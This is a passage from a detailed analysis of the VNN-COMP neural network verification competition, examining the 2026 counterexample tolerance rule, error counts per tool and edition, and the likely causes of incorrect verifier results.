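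The large number of near misses on safeNLP is harder to attribute to hardware. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the benchmark's 1,080 properties and found counterexamples for the other 647. PyRAT also got points for 647 counterexamples. None of these refuted α,β-CROWN's proofs, even with the tolerance, so they must concern the same 647 properties. Both tools had therefore independently submitted inputs that failed the exact check by no more than a millionth on each of the 382 instances that SobolBox lost. If the errors were only in the outputs, both tools would have had to stop within a millionth of the threshold 382 times.

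A more likely cause is a rounding error in the inputs. A search that follows gradients often ends at the edge of the allowed range, as it did at x = −1 in the small network. If the upper limit is 0.1, for example, the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, so a tool that sets the input to the limit and stores it in 32 bits slightly exceeds the limit. Each input in safeNLP consists of 30 numbers, and a counterexample fails the exact check if even one of them is outside its limits. Kaulen and colleagues do not separate near misses in the inputs from those in the outputs, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

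### The 2026 rule

For 2026, the organisers replaced the two rankings with a single rule that treats inputs and outputs differently. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a compromise between two problems.

A check with a tolerance tests a looser property than the original, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a violation of the looser one. However, an exact check can reject a mathematically valid counterexample, such as x = −0.7 above, only because ONNX Runtime rounds differently from the verifier.

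Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the specification with no tolerance. The organisers compute the output on a CPU with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12. If the output also satisfies the specification exactly, they label the counterexample CORRECT. If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, they label it CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. They do not penalise a tool for submitting such a counterexample, but it cannot refute another tool's unsat answer.

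It makes sense to be stricter about inputs than outputs because a network can greatly magnify a small change in its input. Suppose a network computes y = 1000x for x between 0 and 1, and the property is violated if y ≥ 1000.05. The highest possible output is 1000, so the property holds. An input tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would allow x = 1.00005, which gives y = 1000.05, so a false counterexample would be accepted. The same tolerance on the output would only allow values up to 1000.0001, so the false counterexample would be rejected.

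Tools can easily satisfy the input rule by rounding inwards. When the upper limit is 0.1, the next 32-bit number below it, about 0.099999994, is safe. Tools that don't do this risk a penalty for every input at the edge of the range.

The stricter check may explain NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP in 2026. The competition reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of its code. In 2025, NeuralSAT got points for 645 of the 647 violated safeNLP properties and had no errors. The 2026 competition used a different selection of properties, of which 662 were violated. NeuralSAT had 573 valid counterexamples and 86 penalties, which add up to 659. One would expect these totals if the tool found violations as reliably as before and the stricter check rejected 86 of them. But some of the 86 may have been false unsat answers, and the team may have changed the code without updating the version number.

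Ladner and colleagues are less clear about the points for a counterexample that passes only within tolerance. They first write that only exactly valid counterexamples received the "regular score" for a correct sat answer, but then write that the others received "full points", which they explain in brackets as not being penalised as incorrect. "Full points" most naturally means 10, though the explanation would also fit a score of 0. The 2025 results suggest 10, since counterexamples that passed only within tolerance kept their points in the zero-tolerance ranking.

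### A property that is proved and violated at once

A network that returns its input unchanged, f(x) = x, illustrates what the rule permits. The input x is between 0 and 1, and the property is violated if the output y is at least 1.00005. The output never exceeds 1, so the correct answer is unsat.

Suppose one tool proves this and another answers sat with x = 1. The input lies within the range. The output is 1, which misses the threshold by 0.00005, half the permitted tolerance. The outcome depends on what the organisers do with a near miss:

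| Treatment of the near miss | Tool that answers unsat | Tool that answers sat with x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it | 10 | −150 |
| Accept it as fully valid | −150 | 10 |
| 2026 rule | 10 | 10, or 0 on the narrower reading |

In the second row, a tool loses 150 points for a correct proof. The 2026 rule prevents this, and if "full points" means 10, it does so by rewarding two contradictory answers. The wrong sat answer doesn't lower the score of the tool with the correct proof, unless it raises the highest total on the benchmark and so lowers every other tool's normalised score. The smaller 2025 tolerance of one millionth would not have helped the second tool, because 0.00005 is fifty times as large.

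A tolerance also removes the difference between "at least" and "more than". For the same network, y ≥ 1 has a counterexample at x = 1, while y > 1 has none. Under the 2026 rule, x = 1 passes for both because it satisfies y ≥ 1 exactly and y > 1 within tolerance.

The protection for unsat answers also covers some false ones. With the violation y ≥ 1.4 in the small network, any unsat answer is false, because all inputs from −1 to −0.7 are counterexamples. If the only tool that finds a violation submits x = −0.7, and ONNX Runtime returns 1.399999976, the counterexample passes within tolerance but does not count against the tools that answered unsat, so they keep their 10 points. If the same tool had submitted x = −0.8, they would all have received a penalty. The 30 false unsat answers on SoundnessBench in 2025 went unpenalized at zero tolerance for the same reason.

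This gives tools a small incentive to keep searching after the first narrow violation. A counterexample with a wider margin earns no more points, but it can make rivals lose 150 points each. Kaulen and colleagues had suggested research into counterexamples that hold on any hardware, which would have the same effect.

### What a fixed environment leaves open

The tolerance is a fixed amount, not a percentage, so its effect depends on the size of a network's outputs. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.00000095 apart, so the 2025 tolerance covered barely one rounding step for outputs in that range and less than one for outputs above 16. The 2026 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is a hundred times larger and covers at least one step for outputs up to 1,024. But for a network whose outputs differ only by thousandths, 10⁻⁴ is a substantial part of the difference that the property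 is about.

Ladner and colleagues concede that the rule does not solve the underlying problem. ONNX Runtime's output is rounded, so it may differ from the result in the exact real arithmetic that many verifiers assume. Details of how the software runs the network can still move a counterexample from one category to another if it is extremely close to a limit. Fixing the versions and the tolerance makes the verdict reproducible within the competition, but it does not establish whether a borderline counterexample is valid in general.

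The hardware also varied, because the organisers ran each check on the processor of the machine type that the team had chosen. In 2026, nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple used one type and the other ten tools used another. Two tools that submitted the same borderline input could therefore have received different labels, although the organisers report no such case.

Engineers face a further problem because the machine that will run the network is unlikely to match the organisers' environment. Continental concludes in its slides that one has to verify a network together with the environment in which it will run. In a later set, Continental (2026) announced an algorithm that takes the order of additions into account. Without such a method, a valid counterexample in VNN-COMP shows that the network violates the property in one particular version of ONNX Runtime. The violation will almost certainly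 occur on other machines too if the margin is wide, but if the margin is a few millionths, the engineer has to run the input on the target machine to find out.

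## How many incorrect results has each edition recorded?

The organisers counted 71 incorrect results in 2023 and 1,135 in 2026. The increase is weak evidence that verifiers have become less reliable, because one new tool, Agate, produced 955 of the 1,135, and two other tools produced 140 of the remaining 180 on a single benchmark.

### The count for each edition

The competition has had a regular and an extended track since 2024, and the counts from that year on cover only the regular track. Figures marked "at least" in the table are minimums based on the tools named.

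| Edition | Entrants ranked | Penalty | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no ranking | none | not counted |
| 2021 | 12 teams | −100 | at least 26 (Marabou, on one benchmark) |
| 2022 | 11 teams | −100 | at least 42 (CGDTest 41, α,β-CROWN 1) |
| 2023 | 7 tools | −150 | 71 (NeuralSAT 35, NNV 35, α,β-CROWN 1) |
| 2024 | 8 tools | −150 | at least 33 before corrections (NeuralSAT) |
| 2025, zero tolerance | 7 tools | −150 | 62 (SobolBox 55, NeuralSAT 5, CORA 2) |
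| 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 7 tools | −150 | 495 (SobolBox 437, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17, PyRAT 2) |
| 2026 | 13 tools | −150 | 1,135 (Agate 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, CORA 1, α,β-CROWN 1) |

Some of Marabou's 26 "errors" in 2021 may have been correct answers, since the organisers had no counterexamples to check that year.

In 2023, verifiers gave incorrect results on four benchmarks. NNV had 27 errors on Collins RUL CNN, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, and 8 on NN4Sys, whose networks replace components of computer systems such as database indexes. α,β-CROWN made its one error on ACAS Xu. NeuralSAT's 35 were all on a traffic sign recognition benchmark, where it had no accepted answers. A footnote to the published count places these 35 errors on NN4Sys, but NeuralSAT had 83 accepted answers and no penalties there, so the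 footnote probably names the wrong benchmark.

The total of 71 also excludes all 200 of Marabou's accepted proofs on ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers. After the competition, Marabou's results on that benchmark turned out to have a soundness issue.

The minimum of 33 recorded incorrect results for 2024 is based on NeuralSAT's score. The tool had 489 accepted answers, worth 4,890 points, but scored 0. A benchmark score can't fall below zero, so NeuralSAT's total on every benchmark must have been zero or negative before that floor was applied. Cancelling 4,890 points takes at least 33 penalties of 150. The true number was probably much higher, because NeuralSAT had no accepted counterexamples in 2024 and 1,055 in 2025. But some of the 2024 penalties were for correct results in an unexpected format, so the original count doesn't show how often the tools were wrong.

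In 2026, five of the thirteen tools had no incorrect results: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright (a new tool from the University of Kent) and n2v (a Python successor to NNV). Vibecheck had 3,108 accepted answers, more than any tool except α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

### Where the 2026 errors fell

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the penalties were spread very unevenly across them.

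| Benchmark | Instances | Agate's penalties | Other tools' penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 661 | 140 (NeuralSAT 86, nnenum 54) |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 89 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 42 | 15 (SuperSimple 14, CORA 1) |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 46 | 4 (ACT 3, nnenum 1) |
| cGAN | 21 | 18 | 2 (SobolBox) |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 18 | 0 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 62 | 17 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 8 | 7 (ACT) |
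| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 69 | 15 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 0 | 9 (NeuralSAT 8, α,β-CROWN 1) |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 6 | 2 (nnenum) |
| LSNC-ReLU (control) | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| cersyve | 12 | 6 | 1 (nnenum) |
| Four others | 414 | 9 | 0 |
| Remaining six | 735 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,373 | 955 | 180 |

The safeNLP benchmark accounts for 801 of the 1,135 penalties (71%) but only 32% of the instances. Without Agate, its share is 140 of 180 (78%). No tool received a penalty in the extended track, which had six benchmarks and 245 instances.

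Part of the reason is that safeNLP offers the most opportunities for error. The organisers can catch a false unsat only on an instance with a known violation, and a tool that submits a faulty counterexample file has often found a real violation. α,β-CROWN got points for 1,182 counterexamples in the regular track, 662 of them on safeNLP. A bug that affects a tool's answers on violated properties will therefore cause more penalties there than on all the other benchmarks combined.

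But violations alone don't produce errors. Ten of the thirteen tools had no penalties on safeNLP, with 8,495 accepted answers between them. Apart from Agate's, all 140 penalties went to two tools, neither of which was penalised on safeNLP in 2025. Between the two editions, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on counterexample inputs.

### What the totals reveal about the kind of error

The published counts don't separate false unsat answers from rejected counterexamples, but the totals for each benchmark sometimes do. Suppose that V instances of a benchmark have an accepted counterexample from at least one tool, and the other H instances have none. A tool has s accepted sat answers, u accepted unsat answers and p penalties. Each instance gives the tool only one result. At most V − s of its penalties can therefore be on the V violated instances, and at most H − u on the others. This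 gives two lower bounds:

penalties on violated instances ≥ p − (H − u)

penalties on instances without a valid counterexample ≥ p − (V − s)

The organisers can refute an unsat answer only with a valid counterexample, so a penalty on an instance without one must be for a rejected counterexample. On a violated instance, a tool can incur a penalty either by answering unsat or by answering sat and submitting an invalid counterexample.

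The tool ACT, from the University of New South Wales, illustrates the method. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, of which 47 are violated and 139 are not. ACT had 46 accepted sat answers, 132 accepted unsat answers and 3 penalties. It could have wrongly answered unsat on only the one remaining violated instance, so at least two of the penalties were for rejected counterexamples. The list of individual results shows that the third was too, because all three red crosses are on instances that other tools proved. ACT therefore raised three false alarms on ACAS Xu, and the competition detected no false proofs from it.

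On the distribution shift benchmark, which tests a digit classifier on distorted images, ACT's 7 penalties were instead all on violated properties. Its 64 accepted unsat answers cover every property that holds, and it had only one accepted counterexample for the eight violated properties. For the other seven, ACT either claimed to have proved false properties or found the violations and submitted invalid inputs. The totals fit both explanations equally well, but the first would be far more serious for a user.

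The same calculation for every penalty outside Agate's gives the following.

| Tool and benchmark | Penalties | On violated instances, either kind | Certainly rejected counterexamples | Could be on either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, safeNLP | 86 | 58 | 0 | 28 |
| nnenum, safeNLP | 54 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| SuperSimple, SAT ReLU | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| NeuralSAT, SoundnessBench | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
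| ACT, distribution shift | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum, three other benchmarks | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| ACT, ACAS Xu | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| SobolBox, cGAN | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA, SAT ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, SoundnessBench | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 180 | 76 | 3 | 101 |

The 2026 rules can accept both an unsat answer and another verifier's counterexample on the same instance if the counterexample passes only within tolerance. These figures assume that this never happened.

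At least 76 of the 180 penalties were on violated instances, and 3 were certainly for rejected counterexamples. The totals alone don't show that any penalty was for a false unsat. The organisers also publish each tool's result file and the scoring scripts, which readers can use to look up the answer behind each penalty. These files matter most for nnenum and NeuralSAT on safeNLP.

In a few cases, other evidence makes one explanation more likely. SobolBox bases its unsat answers on samples, so its two errors on cGAN may well have been false unsat answers. SuperSimple's 14 errors were all on SAT ReLU, where a valid counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1. The networks have a second output that is positive if any input lies between 0 and 1, and the specification rules out positive values. A gradient search that stops slightly short of 0 or 1 would therefore submit an invalid counterexample.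 This could explain why SuperSimple had penalties only on this benchmark, but it isn't proof.

The cause of nnenum's one error on ACAS Xu is harder to determine. The error was on a violated instance for which NeuralSAT, n2v, SuperSimple and SobolBox had no accepted answer either, while Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample within seconds. One would expect a faulty proof procedure to give wrong results on instances like this, where several searches miss the violation. But nnenum could also have found the violation and written the wrong numbers to its file.

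### Agate's 955 penalties

Agate's errors are easier to classify because false proofs would be very unlikely to produce the pattern in its penalty totals. The table shows the seven benchmarks on which Agate came closest to receiving one penalty for every violated property.

| Benchmark | Violated properties | Agate's penalties | Properties that hold | Agate's accepted unsat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
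| safeNLP | 662 | 661 | 418 | 162 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 46 | 139 | 85 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 17 | 17 | 45 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 12 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Distribution shift | 8 | 8 | 64 | 0 |
| cersyve | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 1 | 1 | 59 | 0 |

The penalties match 751 of 753 violated properties. On Collins RUL CNN, Agate had 17 penalties and no accepted unsat answers, although 45 of the 62 properties hold. If it had been answering unsat carelessly, some of those answers would have been correct by chance. The same is true of LinearizeNN, where 59 of the 60 properties hold. Agate evidently found the violations but submitted counterexamples that failed the check, as its developer also reports.

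The totals prove that at least 15 of the 955 penalties were on properties without a valid counterexample. On cGAN, Agate had 18 penalties but only 12 properties were violated, so at least six of the penalties were on properties without a valid counterexample. On ML4ACOPF, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at most seven were violated and at least eight of Agate's 15 penalties were on the others. On NN4Sys, Agate had one penalty, although α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties.

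NNV's 2023 results show a similar pattern. On Collins RUL CNN, which had 27 violated properties that year, NNV had 27 penalties, no accepted counterexamples and 23 accepted proofs, so the penalties were probably for rejected counterexamples. Its other eight penalties that year, on NN4Sys, were certainly for rejected counterexamples, because no other tool had an accepted counterexample on that benchmark. Rejected counterexamples therefore account for at least eight of the 71 errors in 2023, and probably 35.

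The 495 errors in 2025 are easier to classify, since at least 433 were unsat answers that a counterexample contradicted, though only narrowly. They may therefore include far more wrong proofs than the 1,135 errors in 2026.

### Errors as a share of answers

The number of answers has grown along with the number of incorrect results. Seven tools had a total of 2,689 accepted answers in 2023, and thirteen tools had 24,380 in 2026. The next table shows incorrect results as a share of all answers, counting both accepted answers and incorrect results. "Unknown", timeouts and crashes don't count as answers.

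| Edition | Answers given | Incorrect | Share | Tools left out | Share without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,760 | 71 | 2.6% | NeuralSAT, NNV | 0.05% (1 of 2,083) |
| 2025, zero tolerance | 13,174 | 62 | 0.5% | SobolBox | 0.06% (7 of 11,680) |
| 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 13,174 | 495 | 3.8% | SobolBox | 0.50% (58 of 11,680) |
| 2026 | 25,515 | 1,135 | 4.4% | Agate | 0.74% (180 of 24,306) |

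With all tools included, between one in 200 and one in 23 answers were incorrect. Without the outliers, fewer than one in 100 were. In every edition in the table, one or two tools had a systematic problem, and most had few or no errors.

Excluding outliers after seeing the results is somewhat arbitrary. Excluding NeuralSAT and nnenum as well in 2026 leaves 28 errors in 20,139 answers, or 0.14%. The median tool's error rate, which requires no exclusions, was zero in 2023, zero in 2025 without tolerance, 0.7% in 2025 with tolerance, and 0.06% in 2026.

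The rates also change the order of the tools. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 94 errors and nnenum 58, but nnenum gave only about half as many answers:

| Tool, 2026 | Accepted | Incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79.0% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
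| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

SobolBox had a lower error rate than nnenum and NeuralSAT, even though its unsat answers are designed to be only probably correct and theirs are meant to be proofs. This doesn't show that SobolBox's unsat answers are more reliable, because the error rates combine false unsat answers with rejected counterexamples, and the penalties for nnenum and NeuralSAT may have been for rejected counterexamples. The rates are also minimums, because they count a false unsat answer as correct if no tool refuted it.

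### Tools that entered several times

Five tools have entered every edition since 2023: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, NNV, nnenum and PyRAT. CORA joined in 2024 and SobolBox in 2025. The table leaves out 2024 because of that year's formatting problem.

| Tool | 2023 | 2025, zero tolerance | 2025, 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 35 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
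| NeuralSAT | 35 | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | not entered | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| SobolBox | not entered | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Among the five tools that entered every time, incorrect results fell from 71 in 2023 (3.3% of their answers) to 5 or 38 in 2025 (0.05% or 0.4%), then rose to 153 in 2026 (1.3%).

NNV shows the clearest improvement. Its accepted answers rose from 155 in 2023 to 1,991 in 2026, while its errors fell from 35 to none. On Collins RUL CNN, where it had 27 penalties in 2023, it solved all 62 instances in 2026, including the 17 violated ones. However, NNV lost 19 unsat answers on CIFAR-100 because of the tolerance in 2025, which is a reason for caution. At zero tolerance, it had 190 accepted unsat answers on that benchmark in 2025 but only 93 in 2026.

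SobolBox reduced its errors from 55 to 2 partly by answering "unsat" less often. Its accepted unsat answers fell from 1,122 to 204. On safeNLP, where the tolerance had turned 382 of its unsat answers into errors, it had no accepted unsat answers and no penalties in 2026. Answering "unknown" more often is an improvement for a tool that works from samples, but it doesn't mean the remaining unsat answers are better justified.

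NeuralSAT's record on traffic signs is similar. It had 35 penalties there in 2023 and none in 2026, when it gave no answers. It is missing from the 2026 results for that benchmark, where the organisers omit tools that time out on every instance.

α,β-CROWN has been the most consistent. It had one penalty in 2022 (for the counterexample it failed to save), one in 2023, none in 2025 under either rule, and one in 2026. Its accepted answers rose from 721 in 2023 to 3,164 in 2026. PyRAT's record is nearly as good. Its only two errors in the table were narrow and depended on the 2025 tolerance.

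The tool nnenum had no incorrect results in 2023 or 2025 but 58 in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues list one student and a supervisor as the 2025 team. In 2026, two other developers worked with the same supervisor and submitted the tool from a new code repository, with changes to how it handles convolutional layers and residual connections. It is therefore unclear whether the new code, the stricter input check or both caused the increase.

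### Why the years are hard to compare

The rules for counting an error have changed several times since 2021. Different rules can produce very different totals from the same answers, and the two counts for 2025 differ by a factor of eight.

The benchmarks change too. The ranking used 10 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The 2023 edition didn't include safeNLP, which later produced most of the errors. Even a benchmark that keeps its name can contain different problems, because many proposers draw the instances at random for each edition:

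| Benchmark | 2023: hold / violated | 2026: hold / violated |
|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL CNN | 35 / 27 | 45 / 17 |
| Distribution shift | 67 / 5 | 64 / 8 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 15 / 17 | 20 / 12 |

Fewer violated properties mean fewer chances to catch a tool reporting a false unsat. NNV's fault on Collins RUL CNN would have led to 17 penalties in 2026 instead of 27.

Teams also choose which benchmarks to enter. SobolBox and Bright had results on 11 of the 24 benchmarks in 2026, and neither appears in the results for SoundnessBench, which is designed to expose false proofs. A team that knows its tool is unreliable on some type of network can skip the benchmarks that use it, so the count of incorrect results depends on the team's caution as well as the quality of its code.

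The final count also leaves out errors that teams fix beforehand. It covers only bugs that remained after testing or, as with Agate, were introduced at the last minute. The organisers run each tool on an online platform and give its developers the result files as feedback. In 2026 they also released the platform's software so that teams could do trial runs on their own servers. An edition with better testing tools should record fewer errors even if teams write equally buggy code.

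Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. Whatever its reason, the count also excludes its results. The remaining teams can influence how the report presents their errors. In his November 2025 email, Wu invited the teams to change the draft report by the end of the week. Some reports explain particular penalties in a note and others print only the numbers, so a tool with an explained error in one year can look better than a tool with an unexplained error in another.

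ACAS Xu comes closest to a fixed test. It had the same ten properties, 45 networks, 186 instances and 116-second time limit in 2023 and 2026. The table shows the results on it for the five tools that entered in both years.

| Tool | 2023: accepted | 2023: incorrect | 2026: accepted | 2026: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 1 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 182 | 0 | 186 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 184 | 0 | 183 | 0 |
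| nnenum | 186 | 0 | 183 | 1 |
| NNV | 95 | 0 | 177 | 0 |
| Total | 832 | 1 | 915 | 1 |

On ACAS Xu, the five tools together made one error in 2023 and one in 2026, while their accepted answers rose by 83, almost all of them from NNV. Across all benchmarks, the same tools' errors rose from 71 to 153. ACAS Xu is an old, much-studied benchmark with small networks, and developers have had years to test their tools on it, so its low error rate may not carry over to newer problems. But the ACAS Xu results give no sign that these five tools became less reliable between 2023 and 2026.

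## What caused the errors?

A verifier reads the problem, searches for a violation or a proof, combines the partial results into one answer and writes that answer to a file. Errors can occur at any of these steps. The competition reports give a cause for about half of the recorded incorrect results, mostly in short notes by the teams. Nearly all of those causes are errors in writing the file.

### Wrong bounds and lost regions

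An error in the proof itself does the most harm. Bound propagation needs a correct rule for every operation in the network. In the small network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), the upper line for a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1 is z/2 + 1/2. Suppose a programmer leaves out the 1/2. The tool then computes

y ≤ x/2 + 2·(−x/2) = −x/2,

which is at most 1/2 on the allowed range. For the violation y ≥ 1.5 the tool answers unsat, although x = −1 gives y = 2. The wrong bound looks so tight that the tool never splits the problem, so branch and bound has no chance to expose the mistake.

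Loose bounds can turn an answer into unknown, but they cannot produce a false unsat as long as they still contain every value the network can reach. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer explain in *NeuralSAT* that their tool computes less precise bounds to save memory on networks with many outputs. New operators carry more risk because each one needs a new rule for computing bounds. The NeuralSAT team wrote its own bounds for exponential and reciprocal layers in 2024 because existing work did not cover them.

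The second danger is that the verifier skips a region, as in the earlier example where a bug drops the left half of the range. Advanced tools can do this in more ways because they use the result for one region to rule out parts of others. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records a "learned clause" that excludes that combination from then on. Its parallel searches share these clauses, and it keeps them when it restarts a stuck search. α,β-CROWN derives similar constraints, called cuts, from regions it has already verified.

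In the small network, a correct clause would exclude the case where both neurons are active, since x and −x cannot both be positive. A faulty clause that excludes every case with an active second neuron would remove all negative x, including every violation. Restarting the search would not help, because the verifier keeps the clause.

NeuralSAT also uses a solver to check whether a neuron is always active or always inactive, and it does not split on such neurons. If the solver wrongly classified the second neuron as always inactive, NeuralSAT would leave out the same half.

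Researchers have found bugs in well-known verifiers by running them on SoundnessBench. But in the tool descriptions the organisers printed for 2023, 2024 and 2026, no team attributes a penalty to a wrong bound, a lost region or a faulty cut.

### Failed searches reported as proofs

Some tools have answered unsat without any way to prove it. The clearest example is CGDTest, which received 41 penalties in 2022. Its team describes it in the report by Müller and colleagues as a testing algorithm that looks for an input satisfying given constraints. It turns the constraints into a loss, a number that is zero when an input meets all of them. It starts from a random input and changes it by gradient descent until the loss reaches zero.

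This procedure cannot show that no violation exists. In the small network with the violation y ≥ 1.5, the loss could be the amount by which y falls short of 1.5. From x = 0.5, gradient descent moves right and stops at x = 1, where y is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The search has failed, and the only justified answer is "unknown". The team does not explain when CGDTest answered "unsat", but its description includes no other method that could have supported that answer. The 41 penalties therefore most likely came from failed searches that the tool reported as proofs.

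SobolBox uses a more refined method, and its developer acknowledges the risk. According to the developer's description in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the tool treats the network as a black box and evaluates it on a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the input range more evenly than random ones. It then takes the most promising points and uses two optimisation methods to push the outputs as high and as low as possible. If the resulting output range excludes a violation, SobolBox answers unsat.

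The range comes from values that the network has actually produced, so it can only be too narrow. Bound propagation errs in the other direction:

| Method, for the small network | Range for y | Answer for y ≥ 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 2 | sat |
| Intervals without a split | 0 to 3 | unknown |
| Samples at x = −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.8 | unsat, which is false |

In a network this small, the optimisation step would move from −0.9 to −1 and find the violation. In a larger network, it can get stuck elsewhere and miss the violation. SobolBox's design therefore explains how it could answer unsat on the 382 safeNLP properties for which it lost its points under the 2025 tolerance, although the counterexamples used to refute those answers only came close to violating the properties.

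NNV has conventional methods that prove properties, but its team has added one based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The team uses it because it handles large networks better. NNV's successor, n2v, has a similar method. Neither team says which benchmarks it used this option on, so the report doesn't show which of the two tools' unsat answers are proofs.

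### Unfinished regions counted as finished

A tool with a sound method can still make the same mistake in its bookkeeping. Many verifiers pass parts of the problem to a general optimisation solver such as Gurobi, a commercial product that several VNN-COMP teams list as a requirement. The verifier describes a region and the violation as a set of constraints, and the solver tries to find values that satisfy all of them. The verifier then uses the solver's result to decide what to do with the region.

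| Solver's result | What it establishes | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, with a solution | a possible violation | run the network on the solution |
| Infeasible | no violation in this region | close the region |
| Time limit reached | nothing | keep the region open |
| Numerical failure or crash | nothing | keep the region open |

Suppose a verifier splits the small network at x = 0 and looks for y ≥ 1.5. The solver correctly returns "infeasible" for the right half, where y is at most 1, but runs out of time on the left half. (It would finish at once with two neurons, but often doesn't with thousands.) The verifier should then return "unknown", because the left half is still unresolved.

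The result depends on how the programmer wrote the test for closing a region. If the program closes a region whenever the solver has not found a violation, it closes both halves, which empties its list, and reports unsat. If it closes a region only when the solver has proved it infeasible, it closes the right half and keeps the left half on the list. The two tests differ only when something goes wrong, so a developer who tries the program on easy problems will not notice the difference.

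Errors could also come from the scripts that run the verifiers. Each team supplies a script that receives the network, the property and the time limit, starts the tool and passes on its answer. If a script defaulted to unsat and changed that only when the tool reported a violation, it would report every crash as a proof. A script that searched the tool's output for the word "sat" would also match "unsat", and would report proofs as violations without a counterexample.

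None of the tool descriptions for 2023, 2024 or 2026 mentions a timeout or crash that a tool recorded as unsat. The nearest documented case is Marabou in 2023, where the solver, Gurobi, finished but returned the wrong result. This happened on the ViT benchmark, whose small vision transformers multiply computed values together and use softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Marabou first computed linear bounds and then encoded the remaining problem for Gurobi. The Marabou team explains in a footnote to the 2023 report by Brix and colleagues that Gurobi can report "Infeasible" on ViT problems where one would expect counterexamples.

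A verifier that accepts this result stops searching the region and returns unsat. The footnote does not specify whether Gurobi made a numerical error or Marabou gave it constraints that did not match the network. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem, and the Marabou team said it was working on it. The organisers reprinted the footnote unchanged a year later, without reporting a fix.

This fault produced no recorded penalties, because no tool had submitted a counterexample on ViT.

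### Reading the problem

A verifier can work correctly and still give a wrong result if it checks a different property from the one intended. Ladner and colleagues trace part of this risk to VNN-LIB 1.0, the property format that the competition used from its second edition. The format was a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general logic solvers, and was simple enough for every team to write its own parser. Teams had to do this because the format had neither a precisely defined syntax nor a standard parser, so their tools accepted slightly different versions of the language.

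A small parsing error can change the answer. Suppose a file describes two alternative violations for the small network, y ≥ 1.5 or y ≤ −1. The correct answer is sat, because x = −1 gives y = 2. If a parser treated the "or" as an "and", the tool would look for a y that is both at least 1.5 and at most −1. No such number exists, so the tool would answer unsat for any network. If the parser instead skipped the line that limits x to at most 1, the tool might submit x = 3, and the organisers would reject the counterexample.

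VNN-LIB 1.0 also could not express many properties. It had no way to state conditions that combine inputs and outputs in one formula, or that involve two networks. Benchmark authors got around this by moving part of the property into the network. The report on the 2024 edition by Brix and colleagues contains two examples:

- LinearizeNN compares a network's output with a linear formula in its inputs. Its authors added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side, and another layer that computes the formula.
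- ML4ACOPF checks whether predicted settings for a power grid obey physical laws that involve sines and cosines. Its authors built those calculations into the network because the property format did not support them.

These workarounds kept the property files simple but made the networks more complicated. A verifier needed correct bounds for sine and cosine to represent the property correctly, so a bug in those bounds had the same effect as misreading the property.

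VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and strict rules for types. It supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. Its developers also supplied parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both the old and new formats, and tools fell back on the old format when the new one contained a construct they did not support. The organisers want to use only the new format from next year.

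Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0, and no tool received a penalty on any of their 200 instances. This is mildly encouraging, although only two to five tools competed on each benchmark. However, if a shared parser misread a property, all the tools using it would make the same mistake, and the organisers would see no disagreement.

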